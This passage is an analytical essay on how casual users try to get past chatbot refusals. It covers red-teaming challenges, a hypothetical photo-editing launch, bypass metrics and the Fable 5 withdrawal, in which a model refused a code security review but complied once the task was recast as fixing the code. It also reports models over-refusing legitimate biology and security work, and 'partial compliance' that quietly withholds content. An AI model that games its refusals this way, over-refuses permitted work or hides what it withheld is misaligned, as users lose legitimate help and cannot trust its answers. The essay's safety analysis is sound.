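Public challenges could give curious users an outlet for testing chatbots. The collections that Creo and colleagues analysed include 78,449 conversations from exercises at two successive DEF CON hacking conventions, where organisers invited people to test chatbots. This suggests that many people will accept such an invitation, at least at a hacking convention, but it doesn't show whether they then did less testing elsewhere. A challenge with a scoreboard would suit the enthusiasts whom Inie and colleagues interviewed, who liked puzzles and applause, but it could also attract newcomers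 who would not otherwise have taken up the hobby. An organiser could reduce that risk by asking participants to extract harmless secrets, such as a password, from a separate system, so that the winning methods are less useful outside the challenge.

### A photo-editing feature from design to first scandal

Suppose a company with a chat app and two million users wants to let people upload a photo and describe a change to it. The figures in this example are invented.

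The team starts with a threat model that includes the blackmailer, the organised maker of fake nudes, and someone who wants to make friends laugh and has an account, a few minutes and a photo of a classmate. One humiliating picture of a recognisable person is enough to cause harm, so the team decides that the first release will not change the clothes or bodies of real people at all. Users have to log in. The app keeps each result private until the user chooses to share it, so a stranger can't place an altered picture directly under a woman's own post, as Grok's users could.

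The first time someone uploads a picture of a face, the screen shows the one-sentence rule about people who would be happy to see the result, along with a notice that the company keeps a record of edits. The company then has to keep that record, and its lawyers have to agree on how long to keep it.

Before release, the team recruits 200 people who have never tried a jailbreak. Each has 15 minutes to try to turn photos of paid models, who have agreed to the test, into a picture that breaks the clothing rule. Twelve people (6%) succeed. The team had set a limit of 2% beforehand, so it delays the launch and adds a classifier that checks the finished picture as well as the request. It then tests 200 new people, and three (1.5%) succeed. With so few successes, the true rate could easily be 4%, so the team repeats the test with a larger group before relying on the result.

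It also tries 1,000 harmless edits, such as brightening a beach photo or removing a stranger from the background of a wedding photo. The app refuses 70 of them, and 45 of those are beach photos. The picture classifier evidently reacts to swimsuits already in the original photos. The team changes the classifier to compare each picture before and after the edit, and mistaken refusals fall to 28.

In the first week, 100,000 randomly chosen users get the feature. One staff member is always on duty with the authority to switch it off without calling a meeting. That person watches how many clothing requests arrive each hour, how many accounts send them and how often the same wording recurs. A sudden rise in identical wording from many new accounts would suggest that people are copying the same prompt.

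The team also runs an experiment in which half of the refused users see a plain refusal, and the other half see a reason and an offer to change the background instead. With 2,500 users in each group and about 30% trying again, a difference of four percentage points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Developers could run this experiment on almost any product to test the claim about reasons, which currently rests on analogy.

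The feature then opens to everybody. On the twelfth day, someone posts an altered picture of a newsreader along with the prompt that produced it. Clothing requests rise from 50 an hour to 3,000, and a third of them succeed. The person on duty turns off all edits to pictures of people after two hours, by which time users have made about 2,000 altered pictures. If the company had waited 30 hours for a new classifier and the rate had stayed the same, users would have made about 30,000.

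Switching the feature off is the right decision, even though it annoys people who were using it for harmless edits, such as fixing their wedding photos. X let paying users keep using it for about six days before announcing a block on revealing edits for everyone.

Next, the company removes the shared pictures and contacts the newsreader and anyone else it can identify. It sends a notice to accounts that used the wording once, saying that it has a record of this and what will happen if they do it again. It suspends accounts that made dozens of pictures, because those people had many chances to stop. Treating the two groups alike would either let the worst offenders off with a notice or ban a few thousand people for a single misuse.

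When the repair is ready, another 200 novices test it with access to the published wording. The team then restores the feature to a tenth of users at a time and counts attempts separately from successes. If attempts have fallen, the craze is fading or the notices have worked. If attempts continue but fewer succeed, the repair is working.

### What to count

The number of attempts a novice needs is the measure closest to opportunistic misuse, but it is easy to get wrong. If 100 people try to get past a safeguard, ten might succeed by their third attempt while the other 90 give up. Those ten may have needed only two attempts on average, which makes the safeguard look weak because the average leaves out the 90 people it stopped. It is better to report the share of novices who succeed within one, three and ten attempts. The team should pay testers the same whether or not they succeed, and record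 when each would have stopped if unpaid.

This measure becomes more useful alongside the share of users who try again after a refusal. Let $p$ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds and $q$ the chance that a user who has failed tries once more. If both stay constant, the chance $S$ that the user eventually succeeds satisfies

$$S = p + (1-p)\,q\,S, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)\,q}$$

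because the user either succeeds at once or fails, tries again and is back in the same position.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Eventual success if half try again after each failure | Eventual success if 99% try again |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 84% |
| 2.5% | 4.9% | 72% |
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 33% |

Lowering $p$ from 5% to 2.5% nearly halves the share of casual users who succeed but reduces the share of persistent users who do by only a seventh. Reducing the retry rate also helps. If only a quarter of casual users tried again, 6.6% of them would succeed with $p$ still at 5%. The formula is only a starting point, because in practice $p$ rises as people learn, and a system like OpenAI's stricter boundary for flagged accounts should lower it.

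To measure retries, a team has to decide what counts as one, such as a request on the same subject within half an hour. It should then have people read a sample of the refusals and separate the justified ones from the mistakes. A high retry rate after mistaken refusals is a reason to fix the classifier, while a high rate after justified refusals suggests that users have learned that asking again works. A falling rate may only mean that some users have gone to a competitor or opened a new account.

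A company that plans to measure the time from launch to the first public bypass needs to define "public bypass" in advance, or it will be tempted to argue about the word "jailbreak" afterwards, as happened in the week Fable 5 came out. A team could count a bypass as public once an outsider, following only what somebody has posted, gets blocked output on at least three of five test requests. Even with that definition, the measure depends on a single event, and the time will probably be shorter for a famous product than for an obscure one with worse safeguards. The time from the first public post to a working repair is more informative because the company controls it and because it determines how many people can copy the method. In the photo example, each hour of delay added 1,000 pictures.

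The rate of over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Companies often publish other measures. Anthropic's 85% reduction in biology fallbacks counts every blocked biology request, including the ones it meant to block. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. An average over all sessions doesn't show which users were affected, since a biology student might have met a fallback every day and a novelist might never have met one. A team should therefore report over-refusal by subject and by type of user.

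All four measures can be gamed if a team looks at them one at a time. For example, a system that refuses everything is never bypassed, however many attempts users make, but its over-refusal rate is 100%.

### Why automated attacks don't answer the question

Developers already publish many figures on jailbreaks, mostly from software that attacks the model automatically. In one of OpenAI's tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of high-risk biology attacks, while Astra refused 97.3%. Other AI systems wrote the attacks specifically to defeat OpenAI's models, and OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that protect the public product. OpenAI also warns that the older models' scores don't represent ordinary traffic, so the result doesn't mean that 94% of curious users could get biological weapons advice from GPT-5.6 Sol.

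Automated attackers also don't get bored. In another of OpenAI's tests, an attacker has a budget of $n$ attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt independently has a chance $p$ of success, the attacker gets through with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a probability $p$ of 1% of succeeding, a determined attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, while a casual user who makes three attempts against the same model has a 3% chance. A developer that used the attacker's figure to predict casual misuse would overestimate the chance of success by a factor of about 20.

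Giving attacks different numbers of attempts also distorts comparisons between them. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), one method originally got a single answer for each forbidden request, while another could run five searches of up to five rounds each. A follow-up experiment limited each method to five answers. Another experiment sent 50 forbidden requests to a model 100 times each, without a jailbreak, to test the effect of repetition alone. This is closer to what a persistent ordinary user does, though few people would ask the same thing 100 times.

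A model can also score well against automated attacks by refusing too much. OpenAI says this may partly explain some of the results for GPT-6 Luna, the smallest GPT-6 model.

The attackers in these tests have advantages that no member of the public has. OpenAI's internal testers could often read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' policies, and one part of their automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. That is a sensible way to look for the worst flaws before somebody else does, but a company could do all of this and still not know whether a fifteen-year-old can get a cruel picture out of its app in ten minutes.

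A team could combine the two kinds of testing to estimate how easily ordinary users could exploit a flaw once it becomes public. Creo and colleagues think ordinary users don't naturally invent sophisticated jailbreaks, but they worry that researchers could publish some that laypeople then copy. For each serious flaw that an automated attack finds, the team could write down the method as a forum post would explain it, give that to a few dozen novices under controlled conditions, and count how many can make it work.

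## What does it cost to treat curious users as a threat?

It may be unfair to call most people who push back against a refusal jailbreakers, let alone threats. Grosse and Ebert raise this objection themselves, suggesting that "exploring a new technology" would better describe most cases in their survey. One respondent was writing a book with a chatbot's help and ran into trouble over a gory scene.

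A help page from Anthropic (2026) lists editing the message and trying again as the first option for Fable 5 users who have a message blocked and have turned off automatic switching to a weaker model. Anyone who took that advice would have counted in the British survey as trying to get past a refusal.

The reply is that a threat model describes conduct and exposure, not guilt. An engineer who estimates how many people might lean on a balcony rail isn't accusing them of vandalism. Grosse and Ebert largely accept this. They point out that exploring can do damage when a workplace chatbot has access to customer or payroll data. An employee who idly asks what her manager earns, and gets an answer, has caused a leak even if she meant no harm. They think companies should give such systems guardrails that can withstand many attempts, or possibly not deploy them at all. In other settings, they doubt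 that every case needs a strict defence, and suggest that a chatbot could have a looser experimental mode if the company tells users about it.

The reply works well for measures that burden no particular person, such as blocking the chatbot's access to the payroll file. It works less well when the threat model leads a company to refuse a request, keep a record of a conversation or close an account, because the burden then falls on a particular person, who often did nothing wrong.

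### Harmless requests that models refuse

Models differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests. In *RefusalBench* (May 2026), Weidener, Brkić and colleagues sent 141 requests about protein design to 19 models, five times each. The requests came in sets of three that described the same kind of task but named different proteins. One was an ordinary human protein, one came from a dangerous germ such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and one was "dual-use", meaning it came from a tightly controlled germ or was a toxin, so the work could help either medicine or a weapon. The models refused a fifth of the harmless requests. Across all three kinds, the most permissive model refused 0.1% of requests and the strictest refused 94.6%.

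A high refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean better protection. To check, Weidener and colleagues calculated

$$J = \text{share of dual-use requests refused} - \text{share of harmless requests refused}$$

which is zero both for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six other models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dual-use requests. The measure has a weakness, because the dual-use requests also described legitimate research, and a model that refuses them isn't plainly right to do so. Few curious users design proteins, either.

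Outside testers ran into similar blocks with Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found the model fell back to a weaker one on about 8% of tasks across ten tests, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. But Anthropic's system card for the model reports very low over-refusal rates on prompts related to the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias, which are probably closer to what most curious users try.

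So the worst over-refusal comes from safeguards that Anthropic built against hackers and makers of biological weapons. Those safeguards would still block the biologist if Anthropic dropped curious users from its threat model.

Newer models still show this trade-off. Anthropic reports that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more harmless ones. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, though improved, are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

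A mistaken block can also cost the user money. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does this only in categories where its classifiers make the fewest mistakes, but these include biology, and a biologist blocked by mistake still pays.

### What people do after a refusal

People dislike refusals even when nobody has accused them of anything. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate a chatbot's correct and invented answers to 18 general questions. For most participants, the chatbot also refused a few or many of the questions, with or without giving a reason. The reasons were missing or conflicting information, not safety. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals,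 although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Tuning a chatbot on satisfaction scores alone would therefore teach it to invent answers rather than refuse.

Giving reasons for refusals made people more satisfied only when the chatbot rarely refused. If the same is true of safety refusals, polite explanations will help least in a launch with very strict settings, because the users blocked most often will have stopped caring why. Nahar and colleagues also did not find that occasional refusals made the chatbot seem more careful or its other answers more believable, though they had expected this might happen.

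*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which people found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than ones that gave information or pointed them elsewhere. One of those studies, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), compared five styles of response, from flat refusal to full compliance. People viewed flat refusals more negatively than "partial compliance", in which the chatbot gives safe, general information but leaves out details that somebody could act on.

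Partial compliance has an honesty problem, however. *Let Them Down Easy!* defines it as an answer that contains no sign of a refusal and creates "an illusion of compliance". A user who doesn't know that the chatbot has held something back won't know to appeal or look elsewhere, and may take the vague answer for the best one available. Fable 5's hidden safeguards caused a backlash for much the same reason. A chatbot could avoid this by giving the general answer and adding a sentence about what it left out, though users who know about the omission might feel less goodwill.

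Most of these results concern how people feel about a refusal, but a developer also needs to know what they do next. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeated the same refusal word for word in a sensitive conversation, users either escalated or stopped. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of creative writing with 22 participants, describes users as either reconsidering whether to use AI for the task or wanting to ignore or bypass the refusal, for example with a different AI system. Their willingness to reconsider varied in degree and depended partly on tone and on whether the chatbot asked them a question. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, 34% of users showed some sign of reflection in the less hostile wave of conversations, compared with 12% in the earlier wave. The chatbots in that study usually stayed calm when users swore at them, which sometimes got the conversation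 back on track.

Some users who are refused rephrase, some give up and some get angry, but there are no reliable figures on how many do each. The British survey suggests only that trying again is common.

Wortley's theory would suggest that refusals provoke the conduct they are meant to prevent. This is true in one sense, because people try to get past a refusal only after they have been refused. A company that counts those attempts as attacks is partly counting its own mistaken refusals. It would be more worrying if a refusal made people want something they hadn't wanted before, so that the novelist with the gory scene went on to ask for something dangerous out of spite. These studies offer little support for that, since the irritated people in them still wanted what they had first asked for. To find out whether irritation leads to anything worse, a company would have to refuse some harmless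 requests at random and track what those users asked for over the following weeks, which would annoy quite a few of them.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The most disruptive reaction to a bypass so far had nothing to do with casual users. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent a total of thousands of hours helping to test Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

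Researchers at Amazon then gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. When the researchers asked it to fix the code instead, it complied, and they took several more steps by hand to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, gives this account in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is said to have discussed the matter with US officials as part of a wider concern about advanced models.

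On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence to supply either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, three days after they became available.

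The government said it feared foreign states. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's letter warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government hardened its national security systems. The official also said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it. Different parts of the government may have given the company different answers, but the public record doesn't show whether they did.

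Anthropic said in its defence that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5, and that even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one exploit in the report. If that is right, anyone whom Fable 5 refused could have got the same result elsewhere, and blocking them prevented no harm. But the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it can't rule out that the same approach would have got more out of Fable 5 on harder code, which was presumably what worried the officials.

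Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. She argued that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that a model that can't help with this is worse for defence. She was well placed to judge, having created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first programmes for paying outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic had asked her to review the report, but she said it was not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison quotes. She also believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. More than 80 security executives and experts, most of whom had to take the report's contents on trust, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Techzine later put the number at over a hundred.

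She makes a strong case about the work itself, but she doesn't quite answer the government. Fable 5 had refused one request and then accepted another that led to much the same information, so a safeguard Anthropic had chosen to install failed. Whether that matters depends on what the safeguard was protecting. Anthropic says it was protecting very little, because the work fell within the safety margin.

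She also predicted that any attempt to stop the behaviour would only weaken the model for defenders. The classifier Anthropic trained in response shows that a narrow fix was possible, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often, so she seems to have been largely right about the downside.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 became available again on July 1, after nearly three weeks. Commerce Department researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this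 power before. Others doubted that the power covered models that people use remotely and that are not shipped abroad.

Anthropic warned that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow bypass, almost no company could launch a model. The warning is self-interested but hard to dispute, since every known safeguard has some bypass. If a minor bypass can take a product away from hundreds of millions of people, a company has good reason to fear a curious user's screenshot of one far more than the harm would justify, and to block many harmless requests to prevent it.

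### Monitoring and privacy

With Fable 5, Anthropic also began requiring business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Some had previously had "zero data retention", under which the company stored nothing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many small tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, and sometimes stolen passwords, so a system that checks each conversation and immediately discards it will miss the pattern.

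This is a good argument about determined attackers, but it has little to do with someone who spends ten minutes trying to get a rude poem, because a classifier can block the attempt immediately. Stored records do help against casual users who keep coming back, since a company can't warn someone about their third attempt if it has no record of the first two. But for that, the company only needs to keep a short note of each block, not every conversation.

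Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, said they could not use a model on those terms. After talking to more than 100 of them, Anthropic designed a system that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Automated checks look for serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read anything. Until the system is ready, Anthropic is restoring zero retention for eligible customers. OpenAI is testing its own version, which should detect misuse across related conversations without keeping the data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

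The new rule did not affect home users because Anthropic already kept their conversations for safety purposes. Anthropic says its consumer terms set the period at 30 days, or five years for people who let the company train models on their chats. Those chats can be revealing. In the British survey, Grosse and Ebert found that 26% of people who used chatbots in their free time never removed sensitive information from what they typed, and that 54% of all respondents didn't know companies could use their data to improve a model.

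The business scheme may also create a new problem for curious employees. Its warnings about attempts to develop biological or hacking capabilities go to the customer. Suppose a bored accountant asks the office chatbot how nerve agents work, to see whether it will answer. If the system flags the question, the warning might reach her employer's security team, who know her name and can dismiss her. That would deter most people, if they knew about it. It could also hurt a harmless person far more than a refusal from a company that doesn't know who she is.

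### Mistaken suspensions and appeals

Small error rates add up when a company counts flags against an account. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that monitoring wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, and that three flags in a year close an account. Someone who has 500 conversations a year can expect half a mistaken flag on average. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting three or more is

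$$1 - e^{-0.5}\left(1 + 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{2}\right) \approx 1.4\%$$

Among a million such users, the company would wrongly close about 14,000 accounts a year.

False flags aren't spread evenly among users. A toxicologist whose ordinary questions look dangerous might get a false flag in one conversation out of 50. If she has 500 conversations a year, she could expect ten false flags and would almost certainly lose her account. Under a rule that closes accounts automatically, people in some professions would therefore lose access much more often than people who are idly curious. It would be safer for a person to read the flagged conversations before the company closes an account, especially when those conversations all concern one subject.

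Appeals correct some of these mistakes, and Anthropic takes complaints about single blocks as well as bans. In the announcement thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic told users who thought it had wrongly flagged a request to use a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form. These reports should help it improve the classifier, but they come too late for someone who needed an answer that afternoon. A curious user banned for fooling around may also be too embarrassed to appeal, even if the ban was grossly disproportionate.

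### Outside researchers

People who test safeguards for a living can look like the attackers that monitoring is supposed to catch. As a check on their benchmark, Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 requests that any model should refuse and sent each one five times to all 19 models, for a total of 1,425 requests. The four Anthropic models refused all 300 they received. Software that only counted blocked requests could not distinguish the researchers from an attacker who made 300 harmful requests and kept trying despite the refusals.

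In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued that AI companies' terms of service, and the way companies enforce them, discourage independent safety research because researchers fear lawsuits and losing their accounts. They asked companies to offer a legal and a technical safe harbour to people who do safety research in good faith and follow reasonable rules for disclosing what they find. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers and would protect their accounts from suspension. Longpre and colleagues thought the companies' own access programmes were an inadequate substitute, since a company that chooses its testers can choose friendly ones.

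Progress has been patchy. Anthropic's post announcing its HackerOne programme contains no promise about lawsuits or suspensions. The programme covers only cybersecurity, so a researcher studying how the model talks to teenagers about self-harm would have nothing eligible to submit. X's ban on jailbreaking goes in the opposite direction, since it can apply to researchers as easily as to pranksters.

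Moussouris has seen broad rules do this before. In 2013, an international export control agreement added "intrusion software" to its list, in wording so broad that it accidentally covered people who report flaws and respond to attacks. She spent years in the US expert group that helped negotiate exemptions for defensive work.

A safe harbour would give curious users less protection because it depends on good faith, which companies usually judge by whether someone reported a flaw privately before publishing it. A teenager who stumbles on a bypass and sends a screenshot to his friends has broken that rule without knowing it existed.
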